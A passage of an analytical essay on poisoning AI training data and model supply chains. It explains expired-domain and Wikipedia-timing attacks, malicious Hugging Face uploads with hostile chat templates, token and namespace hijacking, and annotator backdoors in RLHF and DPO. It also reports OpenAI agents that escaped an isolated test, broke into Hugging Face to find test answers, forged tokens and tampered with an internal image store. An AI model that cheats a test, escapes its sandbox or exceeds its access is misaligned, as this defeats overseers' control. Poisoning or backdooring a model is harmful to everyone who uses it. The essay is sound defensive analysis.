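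Over six months, more than 800 downloads passed the test. The true number may well be higher, because a download spread over several machines fails it. But the logs don't show whether the people who fetched the images trained models on them, so far fewer than 800 models may have been exposed.

The biggest lists had fewer complete downloads than some small ones. LAION-2B-en had at least seven a month, while CC-3M had 29. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download every image in a list of two billion. They use subsets instead, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. A poisoned address in LAION-2B-en can therefore also reach people who use only LAION-Aesthetics.

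The team then searched for signs that someone had already done this. They treated a domain as suspicious if both its owner and its images had changed since the dataset came out. They had the original images for CC-3M, and among its domains with more than ten images, only one met both conditions. A speculator had bought it and was answering every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison turned up two more domains, but their owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily.

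The search of LAION-400M also found no attack, but I would give that result less weight. Of the dataset's 408 million images, 175 million no longer closely matched the originals by April 2022, a few months after the release, and 183 million by August. The team checked a few thousand domains by hand, including the 700 with the most changed images. An attacker who needs only a thousand images might not have used any of those 700 domains, and the many innocent changes would have made the attack harder to notice. The result makes widespread abuse unlikely, but it can't rule out a small, careful attack.

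### From 40,800 images to a wrong label

The 0.01% of LAION-400M that cost at most $60 is about 40,800 of its 408 million images. To find out what an attacker could do with such images, Carlini and colleagues replaced some of the images in a private copy of the dataset and used it to train a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with descriptions.

They picked ten target labels, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose images were on domains that could be bought. They replaced those images with a single unrelated picture, to teach the model to give that picture the target label. This worked for six of the ten labels, with each set of 1,000 images making up 0.00025% of the dataset. In a second test, they chose captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter reject a harmless picture. This worked for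 nine of the ten pictures they tried.

So $60 was enough to control about 40 times as many images as one of these attacks used. But the attacker can't write the captions, so they need 1,000 images whose captions already contain the right word. The team set a budget of $1,000 for domains, enough to control around 200,000 images at the share in the table, and chose only labels that appeared often enough in those images' captions. This requirement is no great obstacle for a common word like "apple", but someone who wanted the model to misidentify a particular rare aircraft might not find 1,000 suitable captions however much they spent.

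The success rates are also rough. Six successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Because training is expensive, the team ran all twenty attacks together in one model, where they could have helped or hindered each other.

The tests used a model that classifies pictures, so they provide little evidence about whether swapped images could make a chatbot write insecure code. But they show that an attacker with a very small budget could tamper with enough data to cause at least one kind of harm.

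### What has changed since 2023

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers before publishing. Six of the datasets, CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four from LAION, now offer cryptographic hashes of the images, so developers can discard any image that has changed. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the downloading tool that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The check is optional because it discards images with harmless changes as well as malicious ones, which gives developers who want as much data as possible a reason to leave it off. The three 2023 datasets in the table came out after the warning and still had no hashes.

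The original release of LAION-5B has since disappeared from public view, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found abuse material in it. LAION (2024) published a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, which is still a list of links to images. The hashes mentioned in the announcement came from child-protection organisations and were used to find known abuse material, so they can't show that an ordinary photograph is the one LAION originally saw.

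Some users' address checks may even favour an attacker. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 image-caption pairs from the LAION list and skipped those whose addresses no longer responded. A lapsed domain fails this test, but passes as soon as an attacker buys it and starts serving pictures. The downloader in *Theia* confirms that each file has arrived whole, which catches broken downloads and error pages but not an intact poisoned photograph.

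Nobody appears to have repeated the domain measurements since 2023. Domains have kept expiring, which would raise the shares in the table, but hashes and the withdrawal of LAION-5B would reduce the number of people exposed. The $60 price in particular may be out of date.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and offers complete copies instead. At the time of the study, it made a copy of the English edition on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Volunteers took about 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit, and copies were about 365 hours apart on average, so an attacker's edit made at a random moment had about a 0.7% chance of getting into a copy.

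Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could do much better by predicting when the copying would reach a given article. The copying takes nearly a day. Several programs share the work, and each copies its block of articles in numerical order at a steady pace, so an article copied five hours into one snapshot will be copied about five hours into the next. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, also publishes live statistics on each snapshot's progress. Most of the team's predictions were right to within about half an hour.

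The researchers made no edits to test the rest of the attack because they thought doing so would be unethical. Instead, they searched the public record of edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for comments saying that an editor had undone something. They assumed that the edit immediately before each of these was the bad one, and measured how long it had lasted. About half of these edits were gone within five minutes, but around 32% lasted more than an hour.

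The attacker has to strike a balance, because an edit made too early gives volunteers time to remove it, and one made too late misses the copy. If a is how much earlier or later than the predicted moment the attacker makes the edit, the share of edits that get into the snapshot is

A(a) = (1/|D|) × Σ L_i(a) × (1 − p_i(a))

D is the set of articles and |D| is their number. L_i is 1 if the edit to article i comes before the copy and 0 if it comes too late, and p_i is the probability that someone undoes the edit before the copy. The team knew only a range for the time of each copy. They used the early end of the range to check whether an edit came too late and the late end to calculate the chance of its removal, which overstates the chance of both failures. With the best choice of a, the result was 6.5%.

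The 6.5% figure is the success rate for an attacker who tries to edit each English Wikipedia article once. It is easy to misread because Zhang and colleagues quote it as the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could modify, and Carlini and colleagues describe it in much the same way. To poison that share, an attacker would have to edit every article in about a day, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans would stop them long before they finished.

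The rate is more useful for estimating a small attack. To get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot, an attacker would need about 250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,850 edits, assuming that the developer's filters keep every Wikipedia article. Poisoning 250 pages through comments would take more attempts, about 6,300 on pages that accept them. But people watch Wikipedia for vandalism, and thousands of bad edits in one day would be hard to miss. The estimate also leaves out two tactics, choosing neglected articles and trying again after each removal, that could improve the rate or reduce the number of articles needed.

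Smaller Wikipedia editions were often easier targets. The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more exposed than English, with estimates from 0.95% to 25.3% and a median of 8.2%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between copies, so the timing is easier to predict. Datasets in languages other than English also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

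A poisoned Wikipedia snapshot matters more for some training datasets than for others. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but Graf and colleagues put it at only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training dataset for Olmo 3. They argue that Wikipedia is therefore a poor guide to how exposed modern training data is, and that comments posted on web pages could affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies. Their argument holds for an attacker who comments on pages across the entire crawl, but the size of the source hardly matters to an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents, as long as it holds that many.

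Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot until volunteers had repaired it, but they don't report that Wikimedia adopted either measure. There seems to be no later estimate, so the 6.5% estimate applies to the procedure used in 2022.

Common Crawl has no volunteers to repair pages before it copies them, so someone who owns a website can leave poisoned text up for years until the crawler arrives, without timing an edit or buying an expired domain. In both of the best-known claims of real poisoning, the publishers could keep their text online this way.

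### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Pliny the Liberator keeps a public code repository of jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In early 2025, users found that DeepSeek's R1 model would ignore its rules after a short request that mentioned Pliny by name. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), the article that Banerjee and Aarne relied on, concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository.

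The article's evidence is R1's behaviour. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator say the request worked without a live internet connection, so R1 can't have looked up the jailbreaks. They add that an acquaintance predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to have an effect, which fits the date. But they give no record of what DeepSeek trained on and no passage from the repository that R1 could recite. At one point they write only that the models must have been "trained on or partially informed by" the repository.

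Even if R1 was offline, there are other explanations. Many people have written about Pliny, so a model could have learned who Pliny is and what a Pliny jailbreak looks like without seeing the repository. R1's guardrails may also have been weak enough for this kind of request to work with any name in it.

The article doesn't give enough evidence to settle whether the model was connected to the internet, which matters because the request asks the model to do some research before it answers. In a similar case, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max and said openly that the method relied on the model's search tool finding text planted online months earlier. Some observers called this poisoned training data too, but security researcher Vitaly Simonovich told the technology news site The Stack that it was indirect prompt injection.

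Much of this would be fairly easy to test. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model offline. They could replace Pliny's name with an invented one. If the request worked just as well, that would suggest the repository has nothing to do with it. They could also give the model the first lines of an unusual passage from the repository and see whether it continues word for word. That would be good evidence that DeepSeek trained on the text, but it wouldn't prove that the text weakened the guardrails. Proving that would require comparing R1 with a similar model trained without the text.

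The claim may be true, since developers do collect public code for training. But the evidence Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator present only makes it plausible, and Banerjee and Aarne are wrong to treat it as settled.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's arguments a third of the time (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Meduza (2025) reported the finding under a headline about training data, but it quotes NewsGuard accusing the network of infiltrating "the retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning the pages they look up while answering.

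Blocking the network's sites would stop a chatbot from retrieving their pages but would not undo any training on them. A chatbot could repeat a false claim because of either retrieval or training, but a link to the page suggests retrieval, so the many reports of chatbots citing such sites are mostly evidence about retrieval. The same is true of the report by Nilsson-Julien (2026) that Gemini and other models had cited a Russian outlet under EU sanctions.

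Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often than NewsGuard had reported. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, using four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, but only four of these used the link to support the claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

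Almost all of the Pravda links came in reply to questions about obscure details that hardly anyone else had covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which a search turns up little reliable material, and that there was little sign of deliberate manipulation. I think the first conclusion is better supported than the second, because a network that publishes thousands of stories on neglected subjects may be creating the voids or exploiting them on purpose, a possibility they partly concede. They also argue that successful manipulation would have shown up across all kinds of questions, but poisoned training data could just as well have its strongest effect on subjects that the rest of the training data barely covers. They tested chatbots connected to search engines, so their results can't show what is in the models' weights.

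The best evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the English-language Pravda site and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of an archive that adds around two billion items with each release, but it is far more than the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiments. The two numbers are only partly comparable, because those 250 documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, while the news stories make many different claims.

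Developers may filter these pages out before training, so DFRLab tried to test directly whether a model had trained on them, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The test needed a large model that had only been pre-trained, because the later training that chatbots go through obscures this kind of recall. DFRLab chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but that model's data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed. The study therefore found Pravda pages in the archive but couldn't establish whether any model had learned from them.

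DFRLab got clearer results for older material. Llama completed a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. This is strong evidence that the text was in Llama's training data, although it could have come from a copy on another site. The result doesn't show that Llama treats the article's claims as true, or that RT wrote the article with language models in mind. DFRLab didn't measure how any model answers ordinary questions on these subjects, so it claims more than its evidence supports when it describes training data as "already compromised" and predicts that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew later models.

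The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian influence operation called Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that Meta's filters removed those pages. That may be right, but models tend to recite text they have seen many times, so a page that appeared once could influence a model even if the model can't recite it word for word.

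Some propaganda never reached Common Crawl's archive because of how its publishers had built their sites. Glassbridge, a network of firms that spread Chinese state media, used pages that load their text with a script after opening. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages. Press releases on the same network didn't depend on scripts, and Llama could reproduce one of them nearly verbatim. This accidental protection is weak, since a publisher who learns of the problem can rebuild the pages.

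Pravda's material can also enter training data through Wikipedia. CheckFirst, DFRLab's partner on *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites as sources. An edit with a reference may look credible enough to stay up for months, and every snapshot taken in that period would include it, so the attacker wouldn't need to time the edit. A developer who had blocked the Pravda sites would still collect their claims from Wikipedia.

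Hostile text can also reach models that nobody is targeting. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) collected malicious web addresses that four commercial models had generated and found 2,029 domains common to all four. The scammers were presumably after human victims. The researchers infer that any broad crawl of the web would have picked up these domains, though the evidence is indirect because they couldn't inspect the training data. Still, if this many scam sites get through the filters, a network that publishes as much as Pravda very probably does too.

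Finding out would require a large, openly available model that has had no post-training and whose data includes crawls from 2025 or later. Researchers could give it the openings of Pravda stories, as DFRLab did with RT, and then ask it about the same subjects without a search tool. To separate Pravda's effect from that of other Russian media, they would need claims that appeared only on Pravda, which may be hard to find because the network mostly republishes what others have written.

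## Dataset and model repositories: accounts, names and automatic processing

Model and dataset repositories avoid one weakness of the lists of links that many image datasets use, because publishers upload the files themselves and everyone downloads them from one place. But developers still request the files by name, and the files under a given name can change.

To download a model or dataset from Hugging Face, a developer writes its account and name into a script as "account/name", which fetches the latest version unless the developer specifies another. This is safe only if the account belongs to an honest publisher who has kept its access keys safe, the name still leads to the same publisher, and the latest version is as good as the one the developer tested. Hugging Face's own software must also handle the files correctly. This includes opening and processing uploaded datasets and, in a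 service examined in HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024), converting models from one file format to another.

### Uploads that look legitimate

Anyone can open an account and publish a model, so an attacker doesn't have to break into anything. In May 2026, someone uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter under a similar name. The security blog infosecge (2026) reports that the attacker copied the description page almost word for word and hid malicious code in a file that looked like an ordinary model loader. The AI security company HiddenLayer found the upload among the platform's top trending repositories, with over 200,000 downloads in a day. An attacker can inflate a download count with a script, so this figure doesn't reliably show how many people downloaded the model.

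According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, Hugging Face usually flags potential problems but leaves the model on the site, and users download it at their own risk.

A smaller case from November 2026 better shows how far an unvetted upload can spread. The security research site malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), people had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November, when all five were still online. Two of the models accounted for 1,946 of those downloads, although the attacker had created their repositories only five days earlier. The attacker advertised these two as "uncensored" and set up 12 empty repositories named after models expected from other developers, presumably to attract people searching for those models.

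In those two models, the attacker added a Windows program to the end of the model file, after the weights, in a part that the software running the model never reads. On 26 November, the attacker replaced the templates that assemble the model's input with ones that instructed the model to start every answer with a command. A user who pasted that command into a terminal would run the hidden program. The other three models' templates instructed coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed a common phrase. Antivirus software and the usual scanners for model files did not flag the live files.

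These were not training-time attacks, because the attackers didn't alter what the models had learned. The cleaning tool from malspark can produce a safe file with identical weights. The figure of 2,428 downloads is the number of copies that left the site, although malspark's headline presents it as the number of victims. Loading the models did nothing by itself, and anyone who downloaded either of the first two before 26 November got the hidden program without the command that would start it. A checkpoint with a backdoor in its weights could have spread in the same way.

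Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, also changed how deployed models behaved without changing their weights. They altered the scripts and settings around fifteen models so that the software modified an answer after the model had produced it. Despite the title, this isn't data poisoning either. The attack requires a secret key on the machine that runs the model, and someone who can only upload files has no obvious way to put one there. More generally, though, they complain that developers routinely verify weights and leave the accompanying text files poorly protected, which fits what malspark found.

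### Access tokens left in public

An attacker who can write to a popular repository can reach its existing users instead of having to attract users to a new upload. Programs usually write to Hugging Face with an access token, a string of characters that lets them act for an account without its password. Developers sometimes leave tokens in code they publish, where anyone can copy them.

In November 2023, Lanyado searched Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed API tokens on behalf of the security company Lasso (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, 2023). He found 1,681 that still worked, which gave him access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, 77 of them for organisations' repositories. He could alter repositories belonging to Meta and to the groups that published the open models Bloom and Pythia. To demonstrate this,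 he created a repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account.

Most relevant to data poisoning, the tokens also let him change 14 datasets, which had tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. He doesn't report changing any of them. But an attacker with the same tokens could have avoided most of the losses that make web comments so inefficient. Everyone who downloaded the latest version would get the poisoned samples, and only the developers' own filters could then keep them out of training. Even the 750 or more samples that *SilentCall* needed for a tool-using backdoor would fit in a single update to a dataset. It is harder to estimate how many models this would affect, since people download datasets for many purposes besides training.

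Lanyado told the owners, and many of them, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware, revoked their tokens the same day. Hugging Face had already retired an older kind of token for organisations, but Lanyado found that with a small change to the company's software he could still use one to download private models. After he reported this, Hugging Face disabled read access for those tokens.

Lanyado urged Hugging Face to scan constantly for exposed tokens and either revoke them or warn their owners. Vumetric's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens offered full access to Meta's Llama 2* (2023) says that the platform already ran a tool that alerted users, but a token keeps working until its owner acts on the alert. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes how its AI agents found six publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens in May of that year and used them to write to the platform. In July,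 an agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Exposed tokens were therefore still exploitable three years after Lanyado's warning, and AI agents could find them without anyone telling them to look.

### Abandoned account names

An attacker may not need a token to take over a trusted name. When a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two ways to exploit this.

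In the simpler case, a publisher deletes its account and its models disappear. Scripts that download one of the models stop working until an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name. The scripts then work again, but they download the attacker's files. The interruption at least gives developers a chance to notice the change.

The other case has no interruption. Saraf and Balassiano imagine a company that makes a model for reading dental images, is bought by a competitor and transfers the model to the competitor's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so nobody has to change a script. The company then deletes its old account. If an attacker registers that name and recreates the model there, the attacker's version takes precedence over the redirect. A dentist's software that still uses the old name could then receive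 the attacker's model instead of the genuine one.

This resembles buying an expired domain that an image dataset still lists, except that the attacker registers an account name instead. The research covers models, but dataset names also begin with an account name, so datasets probably had the same weakness.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models to their own customers. On Google's Vertex AI, a green tick means Google has verified that a model can be deployed. Saraf and Balassiano found models with the tick whose publishers no longer existed, registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to them. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the isolated environment where it ran. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the deployed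 service. They removed the code from the models after each demonstration.

Both tests used load-time malware, which made success easy to confirm. An attacker who wanted to poison models could instead upload altered weights and wait for developers to train them further.

The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to names anyone could claim. The names appeared in the main code, default settings, documentation and example notebooks. Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, also offered vulnerable models. Someone who chose a model from one of these catalogues might never have visited Hugging Face or thought to check its account names.

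After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publisher accounts no longer exist and blocking customers from deploying them. The scans might still miss a deleted account if an attacker re-registers its name before the next scan, because the account would exist again by then. Saraf and Balassiano report no comparable fix by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed.

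Other software repositories have dealt with the same problem. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of the software security company Sonatype calls it "repo-jacking by another name". He notes that some platforms use "security-holding" packages, which occupy a name so that nobody else can take it. A repository could also refuse to reissue deleted names, though this would occasionally prevent an honest user from taking one.

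### A conversion service that ran hostile files

The next weakness was in a Hugging Face service meant to make models safer. Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a format that stores only the weights, to replace older formats that can run code when opened, and it offered to convert old files automatically. Any user could enter the name of a public repository, including somebody else's. The service opened the old file, wrote the weights to a new one and submitted it to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The request came from an official Hugging Face account, SFconvertbot.

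To convert an old file, the service opened it in a way that ran any code inside. In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to take control of the conversion process. The bot's access token was almost certainly available in the same environment, since the service needed it to submit requests. An attacker who took the token could send altered models to any repository on the site under the bot's name.

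HiddenLayer confirmed on the live service that its code ran and could contact an outside server, but did not take the token. It also built a small replica of the service and changed the running program there, and the change remained after the page was reloaded. This suggests that an attacker could have altered every model that later users converted, but the evidence for this step is weaker because HiddenLayer tested it only on the replica.

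Owners still had to accept the changes, but they had little reason to refuse what looked like a security improvement from Hugging Face. By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions. HiddenLayer looked at the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft. Those that had accepted a change from the bot together had more than 16 million downloads in the previous month, which shows how many people an attacker might have reached. HiddenLayer examined one of these models, a Google image classifier with 3.8 million monthly downloads, and saw no sign of compromise.

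An owner can't check a converted model by reading it, but can load the original and converted files on an isolated machine and have a program compare their weights. Conversion should change only how a file stores the weights, so if the values differ, something has gone wrong. A match shows only that the conversion was faithful, and the comparison would not detect a backdoor that was already in the original.

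Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the Safetensors software, had listed the software's conversion tool as vulnerable to code execution a year earlier. HiddenLayer says the online service took its conversion script from the Safetensors project. The flaw was far more serious on the service than on one developer's computer, because Hugging Face ran the script alongside the token of an account that thousands of owners trusted. HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could shut down the service or add safeguards, but HiddenLayer's report doesn't mention a fix.

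### The July 2026 intrusion

Automatic processing also gave attackers a way into Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how someone uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing software. When a machine processed the dataset, it ran the attacker's code. The attacker then took control of the underlying server, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to the disclosure, an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion, though Hugging Face did not yet know which model powered it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the intrusion apparently one of the first documented cases of its kind.

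On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet, but they had escaped and worked out that Hugging Face might store material related to the test, including solutions. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Together, these findings make it fairly certain that the agents were OpenAI's.

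Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also verified that its published software packages and the container images it uses to run its services were clean. Its second account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026), followed on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary, which says the agents accessed the contents of only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test they were trying to cheat on. No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. By then the company had closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

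These findings are reassuring about what happened, but as Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, "No unauthorized package shipped" doesn't mean that "no write access existed". OpenAI reports that the agents used public datasets on the platform to pass commands and store stolen data. They also changed a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and opened a draft pull request there, but nobody merged or released the change.

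We can only infer what an attacker interested in poisoning could have done with such access. The most direct attack would be to add a few hundred samples to a popular dataset. A dataset with 100,000 downloads a month would be downloaded about 10,000 times in three days, and those copies would still contain the poison after Hugging Face had repaired the original. It is unclear whether the stolen credentials would have allowed this, since access to the machines that process datasets does not necessarily include permission to change the datasets.

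The agents also forged an access token from secret material taken from Hugging Face and used it to download a private file from a user's account. If the same material could produce tokens with write permission, an attacker might have been able to act as many users without stealing each one's token. Changing the source code could have had even wider effects. If Hugging Face had released a malicious change to its upload software, the software might have altered files from publishers whose own accounts were secure. There is no evidence that the agents attempted either attack, and their aim was to find test answers.

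### Following a name and pinning a version

Developers can protect themselves from some of these failures by pinning, which means requesting one exact version. Hugging Face keeps models in Git, a system that records each saved state of a repository as a commit. Each commit has an identifier computed from the files' contents and history, so changing a file produces a new commit with a different identifier. A script that gives only "account/name" downloads the latest commit. To pin a version, the developer adds that commit's identifier to the script.

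If a developer tests a dataset on Monday and an attacker with a stolen token adds poisoned samples on Tuesday, a training script that requests the dataset only by name will download the poisoned version on Wednesday. A script pinned to Monday's version will still download the data the developer tested. Pinning protects users in the same way when a model's owner accepts an altered version from a hijacked conversion bot.

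Pinning a download to a specific commit should also protect against an attacker who takes over an abandoned name. The attacker's new repository won't contain the old commit, so the download fails and the developer has to find out why. If the attacker copies the original history to keep pinned scripts working, those scripts get the original files.

The pin has to be a commit identifier for this to work, because whoever controls the repository can move a Git version label, such as "main" or "v2", to a different commit. Every downloaded component needs its own pin, including the tokenizer and any adapter that comes from a separate repository. Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching a project's code for model names, even in comments and default settings, because a single forgotten name can bring in an unpinned model. A company that deploys models through another firm's catalogue may have to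 rely on that firm to pin them.

Pinning does not protect a developer who chose a bad version to begin with. For the two malspark models whose templates changed on 26 November, pinning an earlier version would have kept out the new template but still left the hidden program on the developer's computer. Someone who first pinned either model on 27 November would have kept the hostile template indefinitely. Pinning also blocks corrections, so developers eventually have to move to a newer version and examine what changed, which is manageable for a script or a small dataset but not for weights.

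For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to scan a model and then keep a copy in storage they control. This protects them if the original disappears or Hugging Face suffers another intrusion, but the private copy can also be attacked. During the July tests, OpenAI's agents attacked the internal store that supplied software to the company's research machines, and made it save their own content under the name of a trusted container image. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had used the substitute. A job that requested the image by name could have received the substitute, but one that requested it by a hash of its contents and checked the result should have rejected it.

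## Private training pipelines: data vendors, user feedback and software packages

Pinning helps developers who download public datasets, but most post-training data has no public version to pin. Developers buy it, collect it from users or write it in-house, and the people who produce it can poison it without breaking into any system.

### Who writes post-training data

The company building the coding assistant would probably buy many of its example answers from a vendor. One vendor, Mercor, is a three-year-old company that recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

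An expert who writes an example answer controls every word of it. An annotator who compares two answers usually wrote neither, and can only choose which one the model should prefer. Someone who writes a practice task supplies the question and the expected result, but the model writes the attempts. A user of the finished assistant supplies a prompt and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer's staff can change any of this data because they clean and combine it.

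An attacker who controls less of each sample tends to need more samples or gets a weaker result. Poisoning a model is therefore harder for annotators and users than for expert writers, although there are far more annotators and users.

### Why one altered sample may count for more

Most comments posted on web pages never reach a training set, but a contractor's work is much more likely to, because the developer has paid for it and wants to use it. For this work, c and s in the formula for the poison count are both close to 1, and f depends on how much of the delivered work the developer rejects.

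Post-training sets are also far smaller than pre-training sets, but this gives the attacker only a limited advantage, because the share of poisoned samples hardly mattered when Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning. Timing probably helps more, since little or no training follows the last stages of post-training and the model has less chance to unlearn the behaviour. A developer may also go through a small set several times, repeating any poisoned samples.

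The choice of samples can matter as much as their number. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) compared different sets of poisoned examples in three backdoor tests on a Llama model with eight billion weights. With the model, clean data, trigger, intended behaviour and number of poisoned examples held constant, the backdoor worked on anywhere from 3% to 80% of new inputs, depending on which examples the researchers poisoned. Their method of choosing examples raised success by an average of 30 percentage points over the best existing methods of a similar kind. A threshold such as 250 samples is therefore only a rough guide, and a test that uses randomly chosen examples may understate what a careful attacker could do. A vendor or an employee who knows roughly what the rest of the data looks like could probably choose more effective examples than an outsider.

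Banerjee and Aarne add that developers "likely" vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because companies know attackers try to poison the public web but may underestimate the threat from their own insiders. They cite no survey or measurement for this. It is also plausible that developers vet post-training data more strictly, since a set can be small enough for people to read and a bad example directly harms the product.

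A reviewer checking for quality may still miss an attack, for example by approving a function that works but is unsafe. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Their stronger argument is that insiders can study the filters. A vendor may also learn about the filters, without seeing any code, by noting which samples the customer sends back.

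### Poisoned preferences

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports the first detailed test of a malicious annotator. It examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a separate reward model to score answers. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

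In Rando and Tramèr's scenario, an annotator writes harmful requests that end with a secret word and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The annotator wants the model to refuse such requests from everyone except people who know the word. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons.

With 212 altered comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer when the trigger word was present fell from 75% to 44%, so it rated the harmful answer higher more than half the time. Altering 4% of the data reduced the accuracy to about 30%. On ordinary requests, the model stayed as accurate as before even with 10% of the data altered, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack.

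The main model was much harder to corrupt. For models of up to 13 billion weights, the backdoor reliably survived both stages only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were bad. Rando and Tramèr attribute this partly to the attacker's lack of control over what the main model writes. The reward model can only reward harmful answers that the main model produces during training. Fewer bad comparisons were enough when the model trained for longer or the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder.

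One person making 50 comparisons a day could produce 2,100 in about two months, but would then have made one in twenty of the comparisons in the set. A developer who limits each annotator's share of the data would force the attacker to recruit accomplices or run several accounts.

The attack also relied on two choices that a developer can change. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the second stage, which is how the secret word enters that stage. In the dataset they used, the person who wrote each prompt also ranked the answers to it. They suggest giving these jobs to different people. An honest annotator who received a harmful request ending in a strange word would still rank the safer answer higher, making the attack much less effective.

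Some developers now leave out the reward model and train the main model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). This removes the step where much of the poison failed in 2023. *SAFER* (2025) reports that Pathmanathan and colleagues embedded harmful backdoors in models trained with DPO by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the preference data.

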